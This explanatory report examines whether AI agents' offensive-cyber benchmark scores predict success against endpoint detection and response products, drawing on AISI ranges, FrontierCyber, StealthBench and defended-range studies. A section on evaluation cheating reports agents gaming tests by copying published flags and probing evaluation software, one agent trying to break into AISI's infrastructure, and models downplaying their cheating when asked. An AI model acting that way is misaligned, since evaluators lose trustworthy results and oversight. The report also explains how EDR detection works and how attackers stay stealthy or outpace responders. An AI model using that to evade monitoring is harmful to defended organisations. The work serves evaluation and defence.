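# Do offensive-cyber benchmark scores predict success against live endpoint detection and response products?

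## How offensive-cyber benchmarks and endpoint protection work

An offensive-cyber benchmark is a fixed set of hacking tasks, scored automatically, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is security software that records activity on a computer, checks whether it looks like an attack, and can raise an alert or intervene. Most benchmarks include neither EDR software nor anyone to respond to an alert, so a high score does not measure how well the same AI system would perform on a machine with an EDR product. Public bodies already act on these scores. After one recent result, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports.

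The AI systems in these tests are agents, which are language models that run commands and read the results through surrounding software called a scaffold. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over a simulated company network in some of its attempts, with no human help. The network had no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the agent was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* therefore leaves open whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, such as a hospital network where every laptop and server runs an EDR product and a team reviews the alerts.

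### The ladder of tests

Tests of hacking skill that look more like real attacks are generally harder to run the same way twice.

The simplest benchmarks are question sets, in which the model answers written questions about security and a program or a person marks the answers. Many evaluations took this form in 2023, according to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on how the institute's own tests developed. A question set costs little and anyone can run it again, but it measures only what the model knows, because the model doesn't attack anything.

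In a capture-the-flag task, the agent connects to a deliberately vulnerable server where the task's creator has hidden a string called the flag. The agent passes if it returns the flag, so grading only requires comparing two strings. Public tasks also allow comparison with humans, because many people have competed on them and the organisers recorded how long the first solution took. However, competitors publish their solutions, so a model may have been trained on them.

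Ghanem lists other shortcomings. Most of these tasks run on Linux servers, whereas corporate networks also contain Windows machines. The network is at best a handful of containers (lightweight isolated environments) that are all visible to one another, so the agent has little to explore and few false trails to follow. A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how far the agent got, so evaluators add checkpoints or read the logs. Very few tasks model good defensive monitoring, although Ghanem would probably want to check first how well an agent avoids getting caught.

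A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which the agent attempts a multi-step attack. The Last Ones, the AISI range that Mythos Preview completed, has 32 steps in nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the objective as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database. The agent has to move from machine to machine and apply what it learns in one part of the network to another. AISI runs the virtual machines on its own servers, so its engineers control the operating systems and the connections between machines. They can also return a virtual machine to a saved state, which keeps runs on a range fairly comparable.

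Ranges take a lot of time and skill to build, though. A later and harder AISI range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he thinks is probably the right use of their time. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presents an open set of ranges with a toolchain that deploys the machines, runs the agent, collects the traces and checks the evidence of success. Even good ranges leave out parts of a real attack. The AISI ranges that Ghanem described, for example, gave the agent its initial access, on the reasoning that attackers have many ways to get it.

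A defended range adds security products, responding defenders or both. Zero Energy, which two OpenAI models solved in late 2026, ran automated endpoint protection. Help Net Security notes that it had no security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and responds, and no other human or AI responder. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) instead used AI agents to defend its ranges. Attacking agents achieved 41 to 100% success on the undefended versions and 0 to 55% with defenders present. This is good evidence that a score from an undefended range does not carry over unchanged to a defended one. It is weaker evidence about commercial EDR because, as Prinos and Brush (2026) point out in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, the defending agents used open-source tools. Results from defended ranges are also harder to repeat, because a defender may act differently in each run and a commercial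 product may change its behaviour between runs.

The top level consists of tests on working networks, run with the owner's permission. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes an exercise that came close to this. For two weeks, AISI ran several models against a staging copy of its own research platform, which held no real data but had the same detection systems as the live version. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not see. They found a five-step path that AISI's engineers thought routine review would have been unlikely to catch. The engineers then repaired the fault, which was the purpose of the exercise, but this means nobody can repeat the test on the same target. Other researchers also have no copy of the platform on which to check the result.

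### One suspicious event inside an EDR product

An endpoint is any device at the edge of a network, such as a workstation, phone or server. The US government's working definition of endpoint detection and response (EDR) combines continuous real-time monitoring and collection of endpoint data with rules-based automated response and analysis. It comes from *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a memorandum on how federal agencies should adopt EDR.

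Suppose a clerk opens an attachment, and the document starts a script that contacts an unfamiliar server. A sensor, a small program on the clerk's computer, records that the document started the script, which files the script touched and which address it contacted. These records are the telemetry. Microsoft, whose Defender line includes a leading EDR product, says its sensors collect data including running processes, network connections, file operations and changes to the Windows registry (the system's database of settings).

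The sensor looks for anomalies on the computer itself, using rules of thumb and machine learning, and the protection software can stop the script immediately if it matches known malware. The sensor also sends the telemetry to the vendor's cloud service, which analyses data from all of the customer's machines and compares it with threat indicators from millions of devices elsewhere. This gives the cloud service more context than the sensor has. For example, a script that contacts a server may look harmless on one computer but suspicious when it runs on five within a minute.

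If the analysis finds a likely threat, the product can alert the defenders, block a particular action, such as the script's attempt to run, or contain the threat by cutting off an account or a whole machine. An alert alone does not stop anything. The US Legal Services Corporation's *3.10 Baseline for Security* recommends EDR for containment, because a machine cut off from the network cannot spread the infection further. Whether the product does any of this automatically depends on how the customer sets it up. For example, Microsoft's automated investigation may take a corrective action or only recommend one, depending on the configuration and approval settings.

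The alert then reaches the SOC, where an analyst looks at the chain of processes, perhaps finds the email that carried the attachment, and decides whether to act. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of network alert logs from working SOCs, by Yang and colleagues, which found 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them related to true attacks, or about two to thirteen a day. The logs covered network alerts in general, so the figures do not transfer directly to EDR, but they show why an analyst may be slow to respond to an alert. Analysts also hunt, which means searching the stored telemetry for threats that set off no alert.

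### Antivirus, EDR and XDR

Traditional antivirus software mainly blocks malware that its maker already knows. EDR records behaviour, so even an intruder who uses no known malware leaves evidence for defenders to find. Vendors often sell the two together, which blurs the terms. Microsoft sells Defender for Endpoint in two tiers, and only the higher one includes detection and response, so a company that runs Defender for Endpoint may not have EDR. In test reports, "endpoint protection" may likewise refer to the blocking layer alone.

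Extended detection and response (XDR) monitors user accounts, email and cloud services as well as endpoints. In the clerk's case, an XDR product could connect the alert on the computer with the email that started the attack and a strange login to the clerk's account an hour later. A test that uses only endpoint sensors leaves out this additional evidence, so it may make the attacker's task look easier than it would be at a company with XDR.

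Configuration adds more variation. Prinos and Brush count more than 100 baseline policy settings in the product they studied. Even if each setting could only be on or off, that would allow more than 10^30 configurations. They report that the vendor advises customers to start every policy in an audit mode that records what the policy would have done, watch for false alarms for 30 days, add exceptions for their own business software, and only then let the policy block. The same attacker action could therefore be only logged at one company but blocked at another. Prinos and Brush conclude that no single configuration is best for every company. Leading products also contain autonomous components that act alongside the customer's rules. A test result is best read as applying to one product in one configuration at one time.

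### A shared catalogue of attacker behaviour

To compare attacks and defences, people need common names for what attackers do. Most of the field takes these names from ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains its structure. A tactic is a short-term goal of the attacker, such as obtaining passwords or moving to another machine. A technique is a way to achieve that goal, a sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique, and a procedure is how a particular attacker carried out a technique or sub-technique.

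The catalogue grew out of exercises on a monitored part of MITRE's own network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them. MITRE published it in 2015 with 96 techniques under nine tactics. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the part that covers company networks. Benchmark designers can use the catalogue's terms to label the steps of an attack. MITRE also evaluates security products by imitating real groups. It modelled the two scenarios of one recent round on a criminal group and a Chinese state espionage group.

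Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalogue as a checklist and asking what share of it a product covers. For example, the catalogue includes a command that displays a computer's network settings because intruders use it, but technicians also use it many times a day. It makes sense for a product to record the command, but an alert at each use would overwhelm the analysts. It is therefore much easier for a product to cover a technique by recording it than by alerting someone to it. One technique also has many procedures, and a rule that catches one of them may miss another. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 study by Virkud and colleagues in which the detection rules of three products covered about 48 to 55% of the techniques. The study also found that two products that covered the same technique did not necessarily cover the same real attacks.

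In April 2026, MITRE split its Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). An evaluation that reports a single "evasion" rate against EDR may therefore combine attacks that went unnoticed with attacks that damaged the defences.

### Four meanings of "success against EDR"

Claims that an AI system "beat" an EDR product can refer to at least four outcomes:

- The program ran. The product did not block the attacker's code or command.
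- The product raised no alert. It may still have recorded the activity.
- Nobody responded in time. Either no alert appeared, or neither the defenders nor the product's automatic response acted on it soon enough to matter.
- The attacker reached the objective, for example the data or the administrator's account.

One of these outcomes can occur without the others. A program can run and set off an alert a minute later, once the cloud service has analysed the telemetry. An analyst hunting for threats may find traces of an attack that triggered no alert. An alert may sit in a queue until after the data has been stolen. An agent can go unnoticed and still fail because it never finds the database. The success rate for one outcome is therefore a poor proxy for the rate of another, and the first thing to look for in any evaluation is its success test, the rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded.

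In an undefended range, nothing can block a program, raise an alert or respond, so the score records only whether the agent reached the objective. The Zero Energy results show somewhat more, since the agents reached the objective while automated protection was running. But the range had no security operations centre, so nobody could have responded in time. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, is quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* as saying that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team.

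In AISI's exercise on its own platform, whether the agents succeeded depends on what counts as success. The agents reached data they should not have seen, so they succeeded if only the objective matters. If they also had to go undetected, the answer depends on the monitoring system. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, but a more advanced system, with a sensor on the machines, flagged some of their more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

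A model can get better at reaching objectives without getting better at staying unnoticed. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, scores evasion separately. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a sharp overall increase in cyber capability over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models' evasion scores were 52% and 51%.

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" detection and any team that responds. An attacker avoids detection by raising no alert, and outpaces it by finishing before anybody acts on the alert. Outpacing requires an agent to have speed more than stealth. A test that counts every alert as a failure would miss attacks that succeed this way, and a test without responders cannot measure whether an agent can outpace them.

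## What the highest benchmark scores measure

AISI tests models on cyber ranges and on narrow capture-the-flag tasks, each of which requires one kind of skill, such as breaking into a website or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). The best models now score close to the maximum on the narrow tasks and have completed three ranges, The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy. The meaning of these scores depends on how many attempts the agent had, how much text it could process, where it started and what defences it faced.

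### Narrow tasks

AISI sorts its narrow tasks into four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", which typically requires ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. The model could use up to 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run.

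AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* converts such scores into time horizons. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It calculated how long a task can be, in human time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, but the size of the gap is unclear because the suite has only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five in every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

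Each task is a self-contained puzzle, and AISI notes that the suite covers only some of the skills a real attack requires. A horizon of several hours therefore doesn't show that a model could spend a working day inside a company's network.

### Ten attempts at one network

The Last Ones has about 20 machines on four subnets (separate sections of a network). The agent starts with access to the network but no login credentials, and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. In April 2026, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second, averaging 16 steps, and never finished.

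In May, AISI published results for a later saved version, or checkpoint, of Mythos Preview. It finished 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never completed that range, getting stuck in its ordinary office systems.

The figures for GPT-5.5 also changed. The Decoder first reported 2 completions in 10 attempts, whereas AISI's May post gives 3 in 10 and does not explain the difference, which is only one run. AISI may have tested another version of the model. A chart description in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* calls it "GPT-5.5-Cyber", but this is weak evidence because AISI's own text says only "GPT-5.5".

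With only ten attempts, luck can change the result a lot. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 successes in 10, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval runs from about 7% to 65%. An agent would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times at the lower rate, and only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or fewer times at the upper rate. The result is therefore compatible with both an agent that usually fails and one that usually succeeds. The table gives intervals for the other range results, calculated the same way.

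| Model | Range | Completed attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
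| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The intervals for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints on The Last Ones overlap widely. If both had the same underlying success rate, a gap at least as large as 3 against 6 would occur in about 37% of such comparisons (Fisher's exact test). The rise is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own, but the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower strengthens the case.

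The average number of steps completed uses more of the data than the number of full completions does, because every attempt contributes to it. But the steps differ in difficulty, so completing 22 of 32 does not mean that the agent was two-thirds of the way to taking over the network. AISI says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it cannot tell from the step counts whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because it lost track of a long plan.

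The intervals also reflect only chance variation between repeated attempts at the same network. The agent might do much better or worse on another company's network than it did in ten attempts at The Last Ones. More runs on the same range would narrow the interval but wouldn't show how the agent performs on other networks. AISI would need more ranges for that, and because it has so few, it treats its range comparisons as weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks.

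### What AISI's ranges leave out

AISI concluded from the April result only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems on its own once it had been given network access. The Last Ones had no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent that would have triggered a hundred on its way to the database gets the same score as one that would have triggered none. When AISI compared open and closed models in July 2026, it repeated that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and alert penalties.

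The closest AISI has come to a defended-range result since then is Zero Energy, published in December 2026. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find a way into a company network whose designers didn't plant one. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and the agent had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

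Both Astra models succeeded in every run that finished, which is good evidence that automated endpoint protection does not always stop a capable agent. The results do not show how much the protection slowed the agents, because that would require comparison runs on the same range with the protection switched off. Help Net Security reports that the median run lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The range had no security team, which would have had that long to notice the intrusion.

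Several other conditions helped the agents. A faulty router setting let them reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start, so they began like an attacker who had already broken into the network but had no credentials. AISI had also turned off a built-in Windows protection, which worked poorly on the range's nested virtual machines, and the software lacked the latest updates. Mathur says the next version of the range will test starts from both outside and inside the network.

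Some differences from a real company, however, may have made the range harder. Zero Energy had no old, neglected systems of the kind attackers look for. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh, of the NCSC, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. An agent that can solve Zero Energy might therefore find many real networks easier to get into but harder to move through undetected.

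Results on The Last Ones, an easier range, did not predict which model would solve Zero Energy. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. It failed every attempt on Zero Energy. The two ranges differ in too many ways to attribute this failure to endpoint protection, but the results show that a model can lead on one simulated network and fail on a better-secured one, even before any defender responds.

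### FrontierCyber's real targets

Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark uses real products instead of a simulated company. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) lists phones, databases, hosted software and live networks among the targets. Irregular plants no flaws in them and gives the model only a goal and a starting point. The model may have to find a previously unknown vulnerability.

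GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, or 38%, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, or 15%. Irregular assigns each challenge to one of four difficulty classes before any model attempts it, based on such things as how many people have already searched the product for flaws and how many steps an attack would take. Irregular reports these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
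|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The predictions were only roughly right. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. So success on a Hard challenge is not necessarily more impressive than success on a Medium one, although the complete failure on Elite challenges suggests that they really are harder.

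The targets generally keep their own protections, such as passwords, network boundaries and sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot touch the rest of the system. In one exception, Irregular had switched off the sandbox in a common browser, and GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in the browser and used it to run its own code. Under ordinary settings, the attacker would have needed a second flaw to get out of the sandbox.

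These protections make a product harder to break into, whereas EDR can also act after a break-in. Irregular mentions no EDR product or responding defenders in its account of the results. Suppose an agent exploits a flaw in a database program and starts running commands on the server, as GPT-6 Astra's exploit for one widely used database would allow. The benchmark can count a success at that point. On a server with EDR, the sensor could record those commands, and the agent would still have to reach its goal before the product or an analyst stopped it.

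Partial-progress scoring shows the same difference. Irregular places tripwires in its targets, such as planted files and an app with a unique name, so that graders can tell when a model has seen something it should not have been able to see. Touching one earns the model partial credit in FrontierCyber, whereas defenders use similar tripwires to catch intruders.

Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Overall, Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning across evaluations, so it cannot replace a list of the defences that were running.

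### Scores that agents earn by another route

An agent may pass a test without carrying out the attack its designers intended. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as a shortcut to the goal that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. This definition does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Common examples include searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, an agent facing an impossible task tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

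An automated monitor checked the record of each run for attempts to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts by all five models, at rates from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI regards these figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat.

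These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 8 to 14% of the successes were false. AISI also reads the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them. The problem is more serious for evaluators who check only the final answer. They can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated, because when AISI asked models about their cheating, the answers described it as wrong less than half the time. The written reasoning isn't much more reliable. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

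In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents get the correct flag without first exploiting the target. They ran six models on 240 capture-the-flag tasks from four public benchmarks, making 1,435 attempts in total. For each attempt, they reconstructed the agent's actions and checked where the flag first appeared and whether the agent had exploited the target before then. Two language models from different companies did most of the judging. Human researchers decided cases where the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning, and re-judged a sample of the others.

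The agents recovered 1,056 flags. They executed an attack before recovering 72.9% of them. They worked out another 10.9% by reasoning, which a human reviewer confirmed. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, mostly because the task left the flag exposed and the agent could read it without an exploit. Only 17 flags came from memory or an outside source. In one of those runs, the agent could not reach the target and copied the flag from the organisers' published solution, which it found online. A conventional benchmark would have counted that run as a success.

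When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with an executed attack behind them, every model's score fell by 17.4 to 22.6 percentage points. This standard is strict, since an agent that solves a cryptography puzzle by reasoning alone has shown some skill even if it has not attacked anything. The method is also less reliable on very simple tasks, where a real exploit and a shortcut can look alike. But the correction changed the order of the models too, with a correlation of 0.60 between the old and new rankings, so it matters even to readers who only want to know which model is best.

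Flag copying is a particular problem when benchmark scores are used to predict success against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products. An agent that copies a flag from a website runs no attack on the target, so there is nothing for a sensor to detect. The run raises the agent's score but provides no evidence of how the agent would fare against a security product.

Developers and evaluators can reduce some of these problems by using new tasks. Milner and colleagues cite a study in which agents solved 14.4% of the tasks in a reused benchmark but only 6.3% in live competitions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can write working exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI then built a new set from 20 vulnerabilities disclosed more recently. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6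 Sol on the new set, so contamination does not explain its whole advantage.

### The case that scores understate ability

AISI thinks its results may well be too low. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. Its time-horizon tests allow only 2.5 million tokens per task and use a simple scaffold, limits that a real attacker has no reason to observe. AISI keeps them because they make models comparable over time, and because success rates without the token cap would be too high to calculate a horizon.

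The attacker could also improve the scaffold or steer the agent by hand, and AISI did not measure how much a human expert could achieve with a model's help. AISI believes the Astra models can do more than the range showed, because of their novel behaviour on Zero Energy. If a model solves a range every time, its score cannot show what it might do on something harder.

However, AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that block hacking requests in the public versions, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the result. This protection may not last long, because users can often remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones on its cyber tests.

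Repeated attempts also favour the attacker, who may need to succeed only once. If an agent has a 30% chance of completing a range and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. Even if the true rate is 7%, the bottom of the interval for Mythos Preview's first result, the chance is about half. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85, so ten such runs would cost about $850.

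These are good reasons to think that the scores understate how often a determined attacker could reach the objective on an undefended network, but they apply less well to a network with EDR. AISI can reset the range after a failed attempt, but an attacker can't reset a company's network. The first attempt may raise an alert, and the defenders may then cut off the machine, change the passwords and watch more closely. A larger token budget also lets the agent take more actions, each of which the sensor can record.

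## How detection and response change the chance of success

An agent that can complete an attack when nobody interferes may still fail if defenders stop it partway, and this risk grows with the number of steps. Let S be the agent's chance of completing the whole attack on an undefended network, and n the number of steps. If each step independently has the same chance h of triggering a response that ends the attack, the agent gets through all n steps without such a response with probability (1 − h)^n. Its overall chance of success is therefore S(1 − h)^n.

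The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, which suggests S = 0.6 and n = 32. The range had no defenders, so it gives no value for h, and the values in the table are only illustrations.

| h per step | Success on one target, S = 0.6 | Success on one target, S = 1 | At least one success in 100 independent targets, S = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% | over 99% |
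| 1% | 43% | 72% | over 99% |
| 3% | 23% | 38% | over 99% |
| 5% | 12% | 19% | over 99% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 87.5% |
| 20% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 5% |

Over a long attack, an h of just over 2% is enough to halve the agent's chance of success. At an h of 10%, raising the benchmark score from 60% to 100% lifts that chance only from 2.1% to 3.4%, whereas keeping the score at 60% and cutting h to 3% lifts it to 23%. An agent that finishes only 30% of undefended attempts but has an h of 3% would succeed 11% of the time, more often than a perfect scorer with an h of 10%. So a score from an undefended range ranks agents correctly only if they are about equally likely to provoke a response.

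We can calculate h as the chance that a step raises an alert multiplied by the chance that the alert leads to a response in time. If 30% of steps raise an alert and defenders act in time on a tenth of those alerts, h is 3%. If they act in time on a third, h is 10%. The same agent could therefore face very different odds at two companies that run the same EDR product. A faster agent also leaves defenders less time to act, which lowers h even if the agent raises as many alerts.

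The value of h also depends on what counts as a step. If each of the 32 steps takes ten commands, an h of 3% per step corresponds to 0.3% per command. An evaluator who measures how often single commands lead to a response has to count the commands before using that figure in the model.

### Why the steps and targets are not independent

Real defenders consider an attacker's steps together. Darktrace's *Security after signatures* describes a compromised account that caused unusual events in email, cloud software and the network. No single event was decisive, but together they revealed the intrusion. Darktrace sells the product that connected the events, so the example illustrates how alerts accumulate but isn't evidence of how often this happens.

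Accumulation makes h rise during an attack. Suppose h is 0.5% at the first step and rises by 0.5 percentage points at each later step. An evaluator who measured only the first step and assumed that h stayed constant would predict a 51% chance of success, but the true chance would be under 4%. Tests of single actions therefore probably make long attacks look easier than they are.

Differences between companies can have the opposite effect. Suppose half of all companies have nobody watching, so that h is zero, and the other half have an h of 20%. If every company had the average h of 10%, the model would give a 2% chance of success. But the average chance across these companies is 30%, because the agent does as well on the unwatched networks as it would on an undefended range. An attacker who could tell which networks were unwatched, and attacked only those, would succeed 60% of the time.

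*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes a related approach with larger units. It treats each ATT&CK tactic in an attack as a single success or failure, and experts estimate one joint probability covering all uses of the tactic. For example, if the attacker has to move between machines five times, the experts judge the five moves together, so they can allow for the possibility that one noisy move makes the next one harder. The estimate still relies on the experts' judgement, and dependence between different tactics remains a problem.

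The calculation for many targets has the same weakness. At an h of 10%, the agent has a 2.06% chance of success per target, so an attacker with 100 independent targets has about an 87.5% chance of at least one success (1 − (1 − 0.0206)^100). This assumes that failing at one company doesn't affect the attacker's chance at the next. But EDR vendors compare telemetry with threat indicators from other customers' machines, so an attack that one company detects may help the vendor protect the rest. If the vendor needed ten attacks to learn the pattern and then stopped all the others, the attacker's chance of at least one success would be about 19%.

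In the extreme case, all 100 targets run the same product, and it detects the agent on every target or on none. The attacks then succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one success is the same 2.06% as for a single target. The attacker can also learn from failures, which raises the chance again. Having many targets clearly helps an attacker, but 87.5% is not a good estimate of how much.

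### Stealthy and reckless solves

The model takes h as given, but h partly depends on how the agent behaves. Dawson and Wood (2026) tried to measure this behaviour in *StealthBench*. They started from 11 incidents in real security testing where an agent found a genuine flaw but did something a careful human tester would have avoided. From these they built 14 tasks, each a small web application with a hidden flag that the agent can get in a careful or a careless way. In one task, the agent can demonstrate a password-reset flaw on either an account it created or the administrator's account.

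Three language models then read the full record of each run and voted on whether the agent had committed a stealth failure. A run in which the agent found the flag counts as a stealthy solve if at least two of the three models voted that there was no stealth failure, and as a reckless solve otherwise.

Dawson and Wood planned 560 runs, with eight models making five attempts at each task. Some runs failed for technical reasons, and they kept the extra runs from their repeat passes, so they analysed 771. The agents solved 527 of these (68%), 338 stealthily (44% of all runs) and 189 recklessly (25%). The last column of the table gives stealthy solves as a share of all solves.

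| Model | Runs | Solved | Solved stealthily | Solved recklessly | Stealthy share of solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 117 | 81% | 54% | 27% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 92% | 53% | 39% | 57% |
| GLM 5.2 | 119 | 87% | 50% | 36% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 112 | 65% | 41% | 24% | 63% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 70 | 47% | 40% | 7% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 | 59% | 36% | 23% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 64% | 35% | 29% | 55% |
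| Trinity Large Thinking | 115 | 41% | 35% | 6% | 85% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 54% of its runs stealthily, was reckless in 27%, and didn't solve the remaining 19%. A model's stealthy solve rate therefore falls both when it is careless and when it fails to find the flag.

Dawson and Wood conclude that capability and stealth are largely independent. The two models that solved the fewest tasks, Trinity and Nemotron, were the stealthiest when they succeeded. However, this may only reflect which tasks they could solve. Of Trinity's 40 stealthy solves, 33 came from four tasks on which the other models were usually stealthy too.

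Stealthy success seems to depend more on the task than on the model. Every model solved the same one task stealthily on every attempt, while four other tasks were never solved stealthily by any model. On one of those four, agents found the flag in 70% of runs and were reckless every time. These differences between tasks also affect the headline figure, because repeat runs gave the models different mixes of tasks. Kimi K3, for example, had only one attempt at a task that no model solved stealthily, but ten at the task that every model did. If all 14 tasks count equally, the best stealthy success rate, still Claude Opus 4.8's, falls from 54% to about 45%.

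All three judges agreed on 88% of the runs, which shows that they applied the rules consistently but not that their verdicts were correct. No human experts checked the verdicts, and the judges were also among the eight tested models, so they may overlook the same things as the agents. GPT-5.6 Sol's result needs extra caution because the model had to run with its reasoning switched off.

The reckless rate is also different from a detection rate. The benchmark counts deleting data and changing other people's accounts as stealth failures. These are bad practice in a security test, but an EDR product might not raise an alert about them. The tasks are web applications with no EDR, and Dawson and Wood leave a comparison with EDR alerts to future work, so the results give no value for h. They do show that many agents leave more traces than the task requires when their instructions don't mention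 stealth.

### Ranges with AI defenders

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* first tested an attacking agent without defenders on three sets of networks: commercial training labs, eight networks of 2 to 30 machines from an open-source platform, and two larger ranges used for professional and military exercises. The researchers then added defending agents to two of the open-source networks and both larger ranges. The defenders could change passwords, add firewall rules and cut off machines.

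The headline figures of 41–100% success without defenders and 0–55% with them mostly measure the share of flags or machines that the attacker captured within a scenario, not the share of attempts that succeeded. The defended range also leaves out several of the study's own results. On the smaller networks, for example, an attacker who faced a defender on only one machine still captured 60–70% of the flags.

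| Network | Captured without defenders | Captured with defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 with one machine defended; 0 with all defended |
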